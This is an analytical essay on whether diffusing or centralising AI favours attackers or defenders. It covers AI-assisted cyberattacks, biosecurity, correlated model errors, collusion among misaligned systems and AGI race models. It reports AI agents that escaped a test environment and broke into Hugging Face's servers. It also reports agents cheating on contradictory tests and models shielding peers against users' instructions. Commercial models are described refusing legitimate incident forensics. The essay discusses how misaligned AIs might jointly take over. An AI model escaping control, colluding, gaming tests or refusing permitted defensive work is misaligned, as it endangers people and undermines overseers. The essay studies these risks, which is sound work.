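For most of 2026, AI seemed to help people repair software more than it helped criminals. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported on 3 November that large technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update. Developers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, had fixed more than a thousand in the previous month. Experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation, but Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents in the coming months.

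Three weeks later, the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. According to Martin (2026), *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, the attackers combined software that directs AI agents to break into networks with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models. Security professionals originally built this kind of software to test their own defences. One such program, Artex, was reportedly behind a breach at the European Commission in October.

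The two announcements don't necessarily conflict. The attackers were mostly using old weaknesses, such as forgotten passwords and unprotected interfaces, and not the new flaws that AI was helping software firms find. The NCSC said that none of the weaknesses were new and that the tools gave the typical attacker no new capability. But the tools did let attackers work faster, more cheaply, more thoroughly and for longer, so they could now find a forgotten key in minutes when it might once have gone unnoticed for years.

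This looks like the early part of Garfinkel and Dafoe's curve, in which better searching mainly helps attackers find gaps that defenders have left open. But the NCSC also said that good security practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen. In these cases, AI increased the harm from weak defences, which many organisations have had for years, but did not defeat competent ones.

The NCSC's sample may make the situation look better than it is. The agency described the attacks as noisy and therefore easy to detect, and warned that future tools might be stealthier. If some attackers are already using stealthier tools, their victims may not have noticed, and those attacks would be missing from the sample.

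These attacks do not clearly support either restriction or wider access. Restricting the next frontier model would do little to stop attackers who succeed with cheap models that are already public. Giving every organisation a better model would also do little to protect those that still use default passwords.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

The NCSC described many attacks in general terms. Hugging Face has published a detailed account of one, in which OpenAI agents that had left a test environment attacked the company from 9 to 13 July 2026. The agents entered through the systems that process datasets uploaded by users, collected passwords and access keys, and spread to several groups of internal servers over the weekend. They took about 17,600 actions, most of which failed, according to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026).

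AI helped to catch them. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company already used a language model to pick out real threats from its daily security alerts, and the connection between several alerts revealed the break-in. The company published this account on Thursday 16 July and said it had detected the intrusion earlier that week, so the agents had probably been active for about four days. It has since changed its system so that serious alerts reach a person within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that human response had been a weak point.

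To work out what the agents had done, the company then had to give an AI model large quantities of real attack commands. The commercial models it tried first rejected the commands because their safeguards could not distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out. Forlini reports that the models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, and that they "refused a large part of that work".

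Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own servers so that neither the attack data nor the stolen passwords left the company. Analysis agents using the model read more than 17,000 recorded events, reconstructed their order, listed the passwords and keys that the attackers had touched, and separated real damage from decoys. This took hours instead of the days Hugging Face would normally have expected.

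The agents had reached some internal datasets and several credentials, but Hugging Face found no sign that they had tampered with its public models and datasets. According to SANS, a security training organisation, the clean-up still involved rebuilding about a third of the company's infrastructure, because the agents had left behind test code that looked exactly like real malware.

Hugging Face did not know who had attacked it until OpenAI said so on 21 July. Forlini cites a Reuters report that OpenAI's staff began to see signs of the escape only on the weekend of 18 and 19 July, after Hugging Face had published its account. Hugging Face therefore noticed the attack before OpenAI did, even though OpenAI's models were carrying it out. This is a good argument for having capable defenders outside the few leading developers, rather than relying on those developers to watch their own systems.

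The incident is weaker evidence that defenders with less capable models can defeat a stronger attacker. The attacking agents ran on several OpenAI models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased prototype. GLM-5.2 was very useful against them, but mostly for reconstructing what had happened after they were already inside. Reading a log is easier than stopping an attack in progress, because the log doesn't change while the defender reads it.

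These attackers were also less dangerous than they could have been. They were searching Hugging Face's data for the answers to a hacking test called ExploitGym. An employee who helped write the company's technical report said that whenever the agents sent a destructive command to its cloud services, they used a setting that only simulates the result. A system seeking control could have deleted the logs, stayed hidden for months or altered the models that other companies download from the site. The case is encouraging because it shows that a well-prepared company can recover from a capable but not very hostile attacker, though the attack was far milder than the kind that worries Kokotajlo.

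Hugging Face and SANS both advise defenders to choose a capable model they can run themselves and to test it before they need it. Open weights solved the problem here, but trusted access to a closed model could have solved most of it if Anthropic had approved Hugging Face's security team in advance. Hugging Face said its experience was not an argument against safeguards on commercial models.

### Why biology may be different

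A software company can send a repair to millions of computers in a day, but vaccines take much longer to reach people. This is why Dario Amodei fears that someone could prepare a biological attack quickly while a defence took years. The COVID-19 vaccines were the fastest ever developed, yet large Western regulators first authorised one in December 2020, about eleven months after scientists had the virus's genetic sequence. Many people in poor countries waited at least another year for a dose.

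Buterin proposed air filters, ultraviolet light and early detection, which a country can install before an attack without knowing which disease it will face. These defences should work to some degree against any airborne germ, so in Garfinkel and Dafoe's terms, they can cover many points of attack at once.

These defences could be valuable even if they didn't stop an epidemic by themselves. Suppose each infected person infects three others, and each round of infection takes five days. After 100 days, a single case would have led to 3^20, or about 3.5 billion, new cases in the twentieth round. A real epidemic would slow before then as people became immune or stayed at home. But if cleaner air halved transmission, each person would infect 1.5 others, and the twentieth round would have only about 3,300 new cases. Filters could therefore provide much of the time that Amodei fears a vaccine would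 need.

The evidence that ultraviolet lamps and air filters would halve transmission is not strong. In a randomised trial in Australian care homes, published in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in 2025, ultraviolet lamps in shared areas reduced respiratory infections by only about a tenth, and on the trial's main measure the difference could have been due to chance. Buterin hoped for a fourfold cut from air treatment. The trial doesn't rule that out, because the lamps were not in residents' bedrooms, where people could still infect one another. But defenders could face the same problem, since schools and offices might install lamps and filters while most people went on catching diseases at home.

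There isn't much good evidence about the attacking side either. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites one study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase it. Pilz and colleagues say biotechnology particularly favours attackers, and argue that wide access to the relevant models may pose an unacceptable risk. These arguments are mostly based on how biology works, and do not measure how much AI helps attackers.

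In a mid-2025 experiment, the research group Active Site asked 153 people with little laboratory experience to attempt tasks similar to some of those needed to make a virus. About 5% of those who could use AI models finished the core tasks, compared with about 7% of those who had only the internet. This gives some reason to doubt how much AI helps attackers, since it evidently didn't remove the need for practical skill. But the models were far weaker than those of late 2026, and the participants were novices. A trained biologist who lacked one piece of knowledge might gain much more.

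Amodei has the better argument for now, because almost nobody has installed the defences that Buterin describes, and wider access to AI would do little to change that. A hospital with a good model still has to buy filters and pay someone to install them, whereas a software firm can use the model to repair its own product. AI might design a better filter or vaccine, but only one laboratory would need access for that, and factories, clinical trials and budgets would then determine how fast people received it. If biological models spread before those defences are in place, the number of potential attackers could rise quickly while the share of attacks stopped hardly changed.

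*You don't understand the offense defense balance pt 1*, a critique of Buterin's "defensive acceleration" programme, makes the more general objection that technologies have no fixed tendency to help attack or defence, and that peace depends more on politics than on inventions. For example, anti-missile systems can make war more likely, because a country that can block retaliation may feel free to strike first. But the critique accepts that biotechnology is partly an exception. Clean air is especially hard to use as cover for an attack, because the attacking country would have to rely on it to protect its own people from a disease it had released, and a filter that only slows an epidemic would protect them poorly.

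### Whether an attacker has to win only once

Even if defenders have the advantage in software, attackers could turn to biology. An attacker needs to win in only one domain, while defenders must hold them all, so many people conclude that defenders are bound to lose eventually. The chance that defenders hold every domain depends on how likely they are to hold each one. If there are five independent domains and defenders have a 95% chance of holding each, their chance of holding all five is 0.95^5, or about 77%. With a 99% chance in each, it is about 95%.

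The same reasoning applies within a single domain, and Balassone and colleagues list it among several arguments that attackers have the advantage. An attacker needs only one attack to work, while defenders must stop every attempt. Attackers can also let their AI fail and try again, whereas defenders need reliable results, and repairs are slow and expensive in places like hospitals. Balassone and colleagues reply that attackers had no clear advantage in their matches. But these were 15-minute contests over one computer, which leave out most of these problems, as they partly acknowledge.

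A better reply is that attackers often have to complete many steps in a row without being caught, so defenders need to catch only one. If an attack takes 20 steps, and each has an independent 10% chance of alerting someone who can stop it, the attacker will finish unnoticed only about 12% of the time. The agents at Hugging Face gave the company thousands of chances to notice them, and it eventually did. AISI's simulated network had nobody to alert, so the models' failed attempts wasted only time and money.

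This reply works only if defenders can undo the damage once they notice it. Hugging Face could rebuild its servers from clean copies. A city that detects an engineered virus after a thousand people have caught it can't undo those infections, although early detection would still save lives.

The argument that an attacker needs to win in only one domain is much stronger for mass murder than for takeover. For someone who wants to kill as many people as possible, success in biology alone might be enough. An AI system seeking lasting control of the world would also need to protect its chips and power stations, so it would have to win or neutralise several domains at about the same time. Defenders who had lost one domain could still use the others.

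However, an attacker's success in one domain may lower the defenders' chances in the others. An attacker who can break into hospital computers can also hide the first cases of a disease, and one who can persuade officials might get them to switch off their own defences. An attacker might therefore need a clear victory in only one domain at first.

### Why lawful defenders have less freedom

Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, argued in September that network attackers can let an AI agent try anything, but defenders usually can't (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). An attack either works or it doesn't, which gives an AI agent a clear signal to learn from. Defenders get no such signal, because a quiet week may mean that the defences worked or that nobody attacked.

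Mistakes also harm defenders more. An attacker whose program fails can try another, but a defender's agent that blocks the wrong connection may shut down the business it was supposed to protect. Chismon wrote that some board members would see little difference between a successful attack and a botched defence that shut down the company's computers. So a person has to approve each of the defender's important actions, and the attacker's agents keep working while that person decides.

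The capture-the-flag matches support this. Defenders' success rate fell from 54.3% to 23.9% when they had to keep their services running, even though the attackers had not become more capable. The agents were fairly good at making repairs but bad at avoiding side effects, which is the problem Chismon describes.

Defenders have some freedoms that attackers lack. They can hire openly, share information with other companies and test their systems as often as they like. Police can seize an attacker's servers with a court's approval. Someone making a biological weapon has to avoid suspicious purchases and can't openly recruit experts or test the result on volunteers. These advantages matter less against a hostile AI system that has its own computers and doesn't need to hire anyone.

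Some of the defenders' constraints are also easier to remove than others. A developer can let an approved security team submit attack code to its model, which would have spared Hugging Face its search for another one. Making an autonomous agent safe to use on a hospital's live network is much harder. The NCSC is building a system called Cyber Shield that will use AI agents to find and fix weaknesses in government networks and critical infrastructure, but Chismon acknowledged that nobody has yet solved this safety problem. For now he recommends starting with low-risk tasks, such as summarising reports of new threats for human analysts. Hugging Face mostly used AI for tasks like this, sorting alerts and reading logs, where a mistake could mislead the staff but couldn't shut down the site.

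## Whether the defending AI systems would act independently and defend people

Defending AI systems won't protect people if they have the same fault as an attacker, or if they gain more by joining the attacker. This matters most when the attacker is a misaligned AI system, because the companies that build the defending systems use similar training methods and data, as the AI researcher Abram Demski noted.

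### Five developers and one shared flaw

Suppose five developers each have a 20% chance of producing a misaligned system. If their failures are independent, the chance that all five systems are aligned is 0.8^5, or 33%, so the chance that at least one is misaligned is 67%. The chance that all five are misaligned is 0.2^5, or about 0.03%.

Now suppose all five developers use the same training method, and there is a 10% chance that a flaw in it makes all their systems misaligned. Each developer's overall chance of misalignment stays at 20% if the chance of a separate failure when the method is sound is 11.1%, since 10% + (90% × 11.1%) = 20%. Each developer's risk is unchanged, but the chance that all five fail is now about 10%.

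| Misaligned systems, out of five | Failures are independent | 10% chance of a shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| At least one | 67% | 50% |
| At least three | 5.8% | 11% |
| All five | 0.03% | 10% |

Which row matters depends on how many sound AI systems it takes to protect people. In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer described two extreme cases. In what he called the weakest-link case, each resident of a low-lying island builds the sea wall along their own land, and the lowest stretch determines whether everyone floods. In the other case, several anti-missile batteries fire at one incoming missile, and only the best shot counts because a single hit protects everyone.

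An AI takeover is a best-shot case if one sound system can contain all the misaligned ones. People are then in danger only if all five systems fail, and the shared flaw makes that more than 300 times as likely. Releasing an engineered virus is closer to a weakest-link case, because one misaligned system might do it even if the other four are sound. The risk is then the chance that at least one system fails, which follows the same formula as the risk from many human holders. In this case the shared flaw lowers the risk from 67% to 50%, because it makes failures more likely to happen together.

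More developers would help in the best-shot case but do harm in the weakest-link case. With 20 developers and independent failures, at least one system is almost certain to be misaligned, but there is practically no chance that all 20 are. With the shared flaw, the chance that all 20 are misaligned is still 10%, so the extra developers add almost no protection against that flaw.

The middle row applies if the sound systems have to outnumber the misaligned ones. They may also have to be nearly as capable, and Kokotajlo and Davidson disagreed about how far behind they could safely be. The 10% figure is invented, but the case for many guardians depends heavily on the real figure.

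### How often models make the same mistakes

Farmers who all plant one variety of potato can all lose their crop to one disease. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan applied this idea of monoculture to algorithms in 2021. According to *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), they showed that a shared scoring rule can seem best to each person who uses it and still leave society worse off, because everyone makes the same errors. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) lists monoculture among the risks of deploying AI widely. If a few models become dominant, a subtle flaw or harmful tendency in one of them could be everywhere.

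Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used three sets of data to test whether using models from different companies avoids shared errors. One set contained 349 models' answers to 12,032 multiple-choice questions, and another had 71 models' answers to 14,042. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer on questions both got wrong. In the third set, 20 models rated how well 60 CVs suited 30 jobs.

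In the set with 71 models, when both models in a pair answered wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had guessed randomly among the wrong answers. In the larger set, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same basic design agreed more often. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when their companies and designs differed. If that pattern continues, the best AI systems available for defense will also be the least independent of one another.

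Kim and colleagues also simulated hiring by firms that each picked a model at random and interviewed the quarter of applicants it ranked highest. If 20 firms chose independently, only 0.75^20, or 0.3%, of applicants would get no interview. In the simulation, about 20% got none. Part of that is probably because some applicants really were weak and the models agreed on them, but the result shows that 20 separate checks can be equivalent to far fewer independent ones.

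Shared mistakes make it harder for one AI system to check another. When Kim and colleagues had models grade other models' answers, the graders overrated models less accurate than themselves because they accepted wrong answers that they would have given too. For the same reason, a defending system could miss a flaw that an attacker had hidden in software, even if it was really trying to find it.

Later measurements are less clear. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts from GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions whose answers were already known, and found that each pair's errors had a correlation between 0.74 and 0.82. It suggests overlapping training data, similar training from human feedback and similar designs as possible causes. Some of the answers may also have been in the training data.

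But that correlation is weak evidence that the models share a flaw, because all sensible forecasters are wrong in the same direction when something that looked unlikely happens. Even two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors.

*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) generalizes this criticism, arguing that researchers can call agreement excessive only by comparing it with some assumption about how independent models would behave. Suppose two models each answer 70% of questions correctly. If their results were independent, they would both be right on 49% of questions and both wrong on 9%, so they would match on 58%. Now suppose half the questions are easy and half are hard, and each model gets 95% of the easy ones and 45% of the hard ones right. Each model still scores 70%, but they match on 70.5% of questions, only because the same questions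 are hard for both.

Zinner (2026), in *When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?*, tried to remove this effect by adjusting for the difficulty of each question. On 27,842 questions, the typical agreement between models before the adjustment was 0.498, on a scale where 0 means no more than chance. After the adjustment, the typical remaining correlation was −0.018, or almost nothing. A second test of ten models found a small remaining link between different companies' models. The groups of models that failed together barely matched the companies that made them, so buying defending systems from five companies doesn't guarantee that the systems will fail independently.

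These results suggest that ordinary test scores exaggerate how much models share hidden flaws. They are less reassuring about an attack, because an attacker who discovered conditions that make models fail together could create them deliberately. When Zinner gave models severely conflicting instructions, they failed together about 4.3 times as often. The test doesn't show how common such conditions are in real use.

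Models that start with independent judgments may also lose them when they see each other's answers. *Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models* (Aiello, 2026) tested seven open-weight models on three language tasks and found that a model often abandoned its first answer after seeing another's answer and explanation. Larger models were no better at resisting, and a small model could get a much larger one to change its answer. This influence would help if the more persuasive system were also the sound one, but nobody can count on that. Defending systems should therefore record their judgments before they see each other's.

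### Similar mistakes and similar goals

A shared mistake on a test is weak evidence of a shared goal. Two models may both get a date wrong because they read the same faulty web page, which tells us nothing about what either would do with control of a power grid. Two models that make quite different factual errors might still both have learned to value a high score more than an honest result, because both companies rewarded high scores.

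Some evidence suggests that models can pass on tendencies as well as errors. Hughes (2026), in *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'*, reports that a model can acquire violent tendencies from data that another model produced, even if the data never mention violence. This happened mainly when both models started from the same base model, so the danger is greater for two firms that adapt the same open-weight model than for two laboratories that train their own from scratch. Giving thousands of owners the same model to defend themselves could therefore spread a hidden tendency to all their systems.

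Two AI systems with the same goal may not be allies. If each wants to control the world, they might be rivals, just as Francis I of France and the Emperor Charles V went to war because both wanted Milan. Shared training flaws make it more likely that every system is misaligned, but misaligned systems would not necessarily act together.

### Whether misaligned systems would join forces

In the LessWrong discussion that Kokotajlo started about Buterin's essay, Lukas Finnveden argued that several misaligned superintelligences would probably overthrow humanity together and divide the spoils if there were no aligned one to oppose them. They could do this without caring about one another, because each might prefer a third of the world to a future in which people could still switch it off.

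A commenter called GideonF replied that one of the AI systems might gain more by siding with humans. People might promise it, say, 80% of everything for using humanity's resources to defeat the others, while an alliance of three AI systems would give it only a third.

Whether that offer is attractive depends on how likely siding with humans is to succeed. Suppose the prize is worth 100 and the three AI systems are certain to win if they work together, so each would get about 33. An offer of 80 for siding with humans is worth more than that if the chance of success is at least 42%, since 42% of 80 is a little over 33. But if the system thinks there is only a 50% chance that people will keep their promise, the chance of success must be at least 83%. Finnveden agreed that collusion wasn't certain, but doubted that humanity would credibly offer such a large share.

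Thane Ruthenis, another participant, thought the main problem was that people couldn't enforce the deal or check that it was genuine, so the superintelligence would betray them once they were no longer useful. If they asked it for tools to check its good faith, it would supply faulty ones. Even if it gave them a mathematical proof, it might be exploiting errors in the software that checked the proof, or people's misunderstanding of what the proof showed.

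This is a strong objection to any bargain that depends on what a superintelligence does years later, when people are even weaker. Goldstein's model of war between humans and AI has the same difficulty, because nothing holds the stronger side to an earlier promise. The objection is weaker if people get something they can use immediately. For example, if one system reveals where another has hidden a flaw in a country's software, engineers can check for it without trusting the informer. They would still have to consider whether the informer had planted the flaw to discredit a rival.

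AI systems would also have to trust one another to collude. If three systems planned to divide the world, each would have reason to cheat the others as soon as it was strong enough. People who expect collusion reply that AI systems could predict each other's behaviour much better than humans could. That is most plausible for copies of one model, so a lack of diversity could make AI systems more likely both to fail in the same way and to collude.

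*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) suggests giving an AI agent a bounty for reporting a conspiracy, once a person or another system has confirmed the report. Separate agents that don't compete with the others could monitor them, and would earn rewards only for detecting collusion. They wouldn't have to catch every case, since a fair chance of exposure might deter the rest. If each conspirator has an independent 10% chance of reporting the plot, the chance that at least one does is 41% with five conspirators and 88% with 20. But a bounty that people control would be a weak incentive for a system that expects to take everything from them.

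A defending system could also fail people by neglecting important defences. Kokotajlo suggested that a misaligned AI might make a show of pursuing many defensive projects while neglecting the few that would stop it. Davidson proposed that its developer ask it for the 50 most promising defences and get a separate list from human experts. If the experts listed an excellent defence that the AI had left out, that would be suspicious, and the developer could train the AI not to hold back.

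Kokotajlo doubted that employees would agree on what an omission meant. He pointed out that OpenAI could do little to prevent a concentration of power and most people still wouldn't conclude that the company was malign. Finnveden thought the check could have a substantial effect if a whole company backed it, and Kokotajlo accepted that this would be different from a few worried employees doing so. Lists from rival companies' systems would provide another comparison, as long as those systems didn't all leave out the same defence.

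### Drexler's case for dividing the work

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argued that people can use AI systems they don't trust if they arrange the work to make collusion between the systems very difficult. He repeated the argument in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, which lists the conditions that help or disrupt collusion.

| Collusion is easier when | Collusion is harder when |
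|---|---|
| Few systems need to take part | Many systems need to take part |
| An alliance works even if some refuse | One refusal can ruin it |
| The systems have similar histories and goals | Their histories differ and their goals conflict |
| Any two systems can communicate | Information passes through only a few channels |
| They deal with each other repeatedly and see what the others do | Each makes a single decision and sees little |
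| They all know about these conditions | They lack this knowledge |

In Drexler's design, several AI systems compete to propose plans, and others compete to find flaws in them. People choose a plan with the help of AI advisers. Specialised agents then carry it out in small steps, while separate systems monitor the budget, the schedule and compliance with the law. The models don't change between problems and keep no memory of earlier ones, so a critic can't reward a system that helped it before.

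Hirshleifer's best-shot case favors people here, because a single honest critic can expose a dishonest plan. The critic only has to do better at its own task by reporting the fault than by hiding it, even if it doesn't care about people in general. Drexler concluded that several systems could be trustworthy together even if none was trustworthy by itself.

The usual objection is that systems much cleverer than their designers may cooperate in ways the designers didn't foresee. If they would all gain from an alliance, each has a reason to look for one. Drexler's design can reduce their opportunities, but nobody has tested it on superintelligent systems. It also depends on the critics having different blind spots, because a fault they all overlook will go unreported even if they can't communicate.

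Another limitation, which matters more for the choice between concentration and diffusion, is that Drexler's conditions describe systems arranged by one operator, who controls what each one remembers and which others it can contact. If thousands of organisations run their own agents, those agents may be varied, but they will also have memories, internet access and repeated dealings with one another, all of which make collusion easier. This makes Bostrom's suggestion that a single developer might be better able to build a balanced set of AIs seem more plausible, provided that people can trust the developer.

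The attack on Hugging Face shows that having many AI agents is not enough to make them act independently. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents meant to work in isolation had cooperated, and that about 95% of those involved in the attack were copies of one OpenAI model. The agents were very similar and could talk to one another, and most of the other conditions on Drexler's list were also missing.

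### Whether models protect or report one another

In one of several 2026 experiments on how current AI models treat each other, all eight models tested sometimes protected another model against their users' instructions (Potter et al., *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*). If defending AI systems protected an attacking system in this way, having more defenders would help little.

*Peer preservation in LLMs*, a replication, confirmed that the behaviour exists but suggested a less worrying explanation. The researchers changed the scenario so that a low mark would get a human colleague fired instead of getting an AI system shut down. Across four models, they found no significant difference in how much the models protected the human and the AI. That counts against a special loyalty to other AI systems, though the replication didn't establish why the models behaved this way. Even if the cause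 is general sympathy, an AI that spares a dangerous system would still be a poor defender.

Some models do treat members of their own family better in other situations. Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026), in *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, tested five models in seven settings where they could show concern for another AI system. For example, a model could comfort an assistant after a hostile review, or give up its place in a queue for computing power. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed more concern for models from their own family, while Grok 4.3 showed less for other copies of Grok. Averaged across the settings, how a model treated its own family and how it treated others differed by up to 13 percentage points.

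These results aren't evidence of collusion, and Cassel and colleagues say nobody has established a link between such concern and collusion in current models. Claude was also more willing to help when helping required less sacrifice, and joining a takeover attempt would presumably require far more sacrifice than a kind message. Still, the results are a reason to have one company's model check another's, and to test each pairing first.

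Another experiment tested whether AI agents copy a teammate's cheating or honesty. Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026), in *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, formed 420 teams of three AI agents, using seven models. Each agent had a programming task in which one of the five tests contradicted the instructions, so the agent could pass all five only by cheating. The researchers scripted a fourth teammate to say it had cheated, say it had reported the problem honestly, or stay silent.

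With a silent teammate, agents cheated 62.9% of the time. The figure rose to 66.2% when the teammate admitted cheating and fell to 55.7% when it had been honest. The honest teammate had a larger effect than the cheating one, which is mildly encouraging if one sound system could influence the rest. But teammates affected only models that hadn't already settled on cheating or honesty. When agents were told that a human auditor would read the team's messages, they discussed their tasks against instructions about twice as often.

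The agents that attacked Hugging Face seem to have been little inclined to report one another. According to SmarterX, investigators found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none of them did so.

A varied group of defending models is of little use if they don't report the attacks they notice. If four different models all notice an attack and each independently has a 10% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 34%. A single model that reports 90% of the attacks it notices would do much better, unless it had the attacker's flaw and noticed nothing. An organisation could use several models and train all of them to report, but if every developer used the same training method, a fault in that method could stop all the models from reporting.

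## Merging AI development into one project or keeping several

A government could reduce the leading AI developers to one by merging them or by closing all but the best. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), according to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's *Against racing to AGI* (2025). AGI here means AI at least as capable as the most competent people at every kind of mental work. Supporters of a single project hope it could stop to test its systems without a rival overtaking it. Critics reply that whoever ran it would be well placed to seize power.

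### How a race makes developers less careful

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, model a race in which developers give up safety to gain speed. Each of n teams has a capability c, equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and μ. Each team then chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s finishes first. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

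A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. When μ is high, skill mostly decides the race, and a team gains little by cutting corners.

Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself, and all of them choose the same s. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Each extra win is worth s × e to that team, because its own victory is worth s and a rival's is worth s × (1 − e). But the team would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and those wins are now more dangerous, which costs it ε/n. Teams stop cutting corners when the gain equals the cost:

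s = μ/(e × n)

If this is more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. Armstrong and colleagues also work out what happens when teams know their own capability or everyone's. The table shows the chance of disaster from their formulas when μ is 1.

| What each team knows | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
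| Only its own | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

In this model, extra teams and extra enmity both raise the danger. More surprisingly, so does information, because a team that knows it is weak has reason to gamble, and a leader that knows a rival is close can't take many precautions without risking its lead. When all capabilities are public, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the level of enmity, e. A leader only 0.2 ahead of a bitter rival (e = 1) therefore takes a fifth of the possible precautions.

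That complicates the case for AI companies publishing more about their progress. An inspector could avoid this problem by checking a company's precautions without telling competitors how capable its models are.

More teams don't always make the race more dangerous. If μ is 10, e is 1 and each team knows only its own capability, the risk is 1.3% with two teams and 0.5% with five. Only weak teams cut corners in that case, and the strongest of five teams is rarely weak. Nobody has measured μ or e for real AI companies, so the model is more useful for showing whether each factor raises or lowers the risk than for predicting how large the risk is.

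In this model, merging all projects into one prevents disaster, because a team with no rivals gains nothing by cutting corners and so would choose complete safety. This result depends on two generous assumptions. The first is that any team can make its AI completely safe if it is willing to go slowly. The second is that a working AI is a success whoever controls it, even if the team that built it uses it to overthrow a government.

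The model also assumes that the first AI decides the outcome. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that teams would fear losing less if the runner-up could still catch up, which would give them less reason to hurry. In the model, this works like lower enmity. With five teams that know nothing about anyone's capability, and μ at 1, lowering enmity (e) from 1 to 0.25 cuts the risk posed by the first AI from 80% to 20%.

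But the other four teams would then finish their systems too, and five independent 20% risks again give a 67% chance of at least one disaster. So if a single unsafe system can cause a disaster, a calmer race may not be much safer unless the safe systems can contain the unsafe one.

### Whether a merger would end the race

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) considers what would change if the West (in practice, mostly the United States) had one project instead of several. It accepts that American companies would race less, though perhaps not by much, because teams inside the project might still compete and regulation could have restrained separate companies anyway. Competition also gives companies reasons to examine one another's systems, publish safety research and build products that customers trust.

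Merging American AI projects could either ease or intensify the race with China. Pooling chips might speed up the merged project and lengthen its lead, which would leave more time to pause later and could therefore reduce racing. But China might respond by merging its own developers, or by blockading Taiwan, where most of the best AI chips are made. A single project might also be slow and bureaucratic, with fewer people trying different ideas. And politicians who had justified the project by the need to beat China would find it hard to stop at the crucial moment.

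In the race model, a hostile reaction could cancel the benefit of a merger. Suppose μ is 1 and a merger replaces five teams with two, one American and one Chinese. If nobody knows anyone's capability and hostility between teams (e) stays at 1, the risk falls from 80% to 50%. But national projects may be more hostile to each other than companies are. If the merger raises e from 0.5 to 1, the risk falls only from 60% to 50%. If all capabilities are public, the same changes leave the risk at about 67%.

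### Power and security in a single project

Forethought is more confident that a merger would concentrate power. The merged project would control more resources than any company does now, and it would have no rival laboratory to expose its wrongdoing. Without competitors to take its customers, it would also have less reason to sell its best systems, so the rest of the world would have weaker AI.

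A single project would also be closer to the government. Officials have limited time, and there is only one president, so one project would probably get more of their attention than each of several companies would. That makes the project and the government less likely to check each other.

Good design might limit the damage. For example, the government could let many companies adapt the project's models and compete to sell them, and forbid the project from lobbying politicians or investing in the media. Forethought thinks these rules would be weaker than real competition. A company that stops serving its customers loses them to competitors, but a government can change its rules, and a very powerful project might ignore them.

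Security against theft is harder to judge. A single project would have fewer systems to protect and could use the government's best security. It would also be a more valuable target, so foreign spies might attack it earlier and harder. If it grew larger than all the companies it replaced, it might have more employees and buildings for spies to exploit. The government could also protect the companies without merging them, or require them to protect themselves.

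A commenter on Forethought's analysis objected that several projects are only as secure as the weakest of them. If each of five companies has an independent 10% chance of having its model stolen, the chance that at least one model is stolen is 41%. By this standard, a merged project is more secure unless the extra attacks it attracts raise its chance of theft above 41%. The objection is strong if all five companies hold comparable models, but if only one holds a really dangerous model, the security of the other four matters much less.

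### Forethought's verdict and the replies

Forethought concludes that centralising AI development is probably net bad because it would concentrate power, but it calls this conclusion very uncertain and warns against being confident that a merger would be good. It thinks the difference between good and bad versions of either arrangement matters more than the number of projects. A well-run single project could be safer than several companies that waste effort on badly designed rules.

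Whether one project is safer than several depends partly on how likely an AI takeover is. Forethought puts the chance of a catastrophe from misalignment below 10% and says a higher figure could change its answer. In response, some commenters argued that power concentration matters only if people still control the AI that holds the power. Someone who thinks misalignment is much more likely than Forethought does might reasonably accept a greater risk of dictatorship to make misalignment less likely.

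One reply applies Bostrom's urn of inventions to AI development. Each project draws a ball when it builds a powerful AI, and some of the balls are misaligned systems. If a single misaligned system could cause a catastrophe, it is safest to make as few draws as possible. Forethought's discussion of racing only partly covers this point, because the danger would grow with the number of projects even if none of them were racing.

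This is a good objection, but the number of chances of producing a bad system depends on how many models are trained, not how many projects train them. A merged project with everyone's chips could train just as many models as the separate companies did. Merging lowers the risk only if the project chooses to build fewer systems, or if one safety team checks them all more carefully than separate teams would. It also removes the independent systems that might restrain a bad one.

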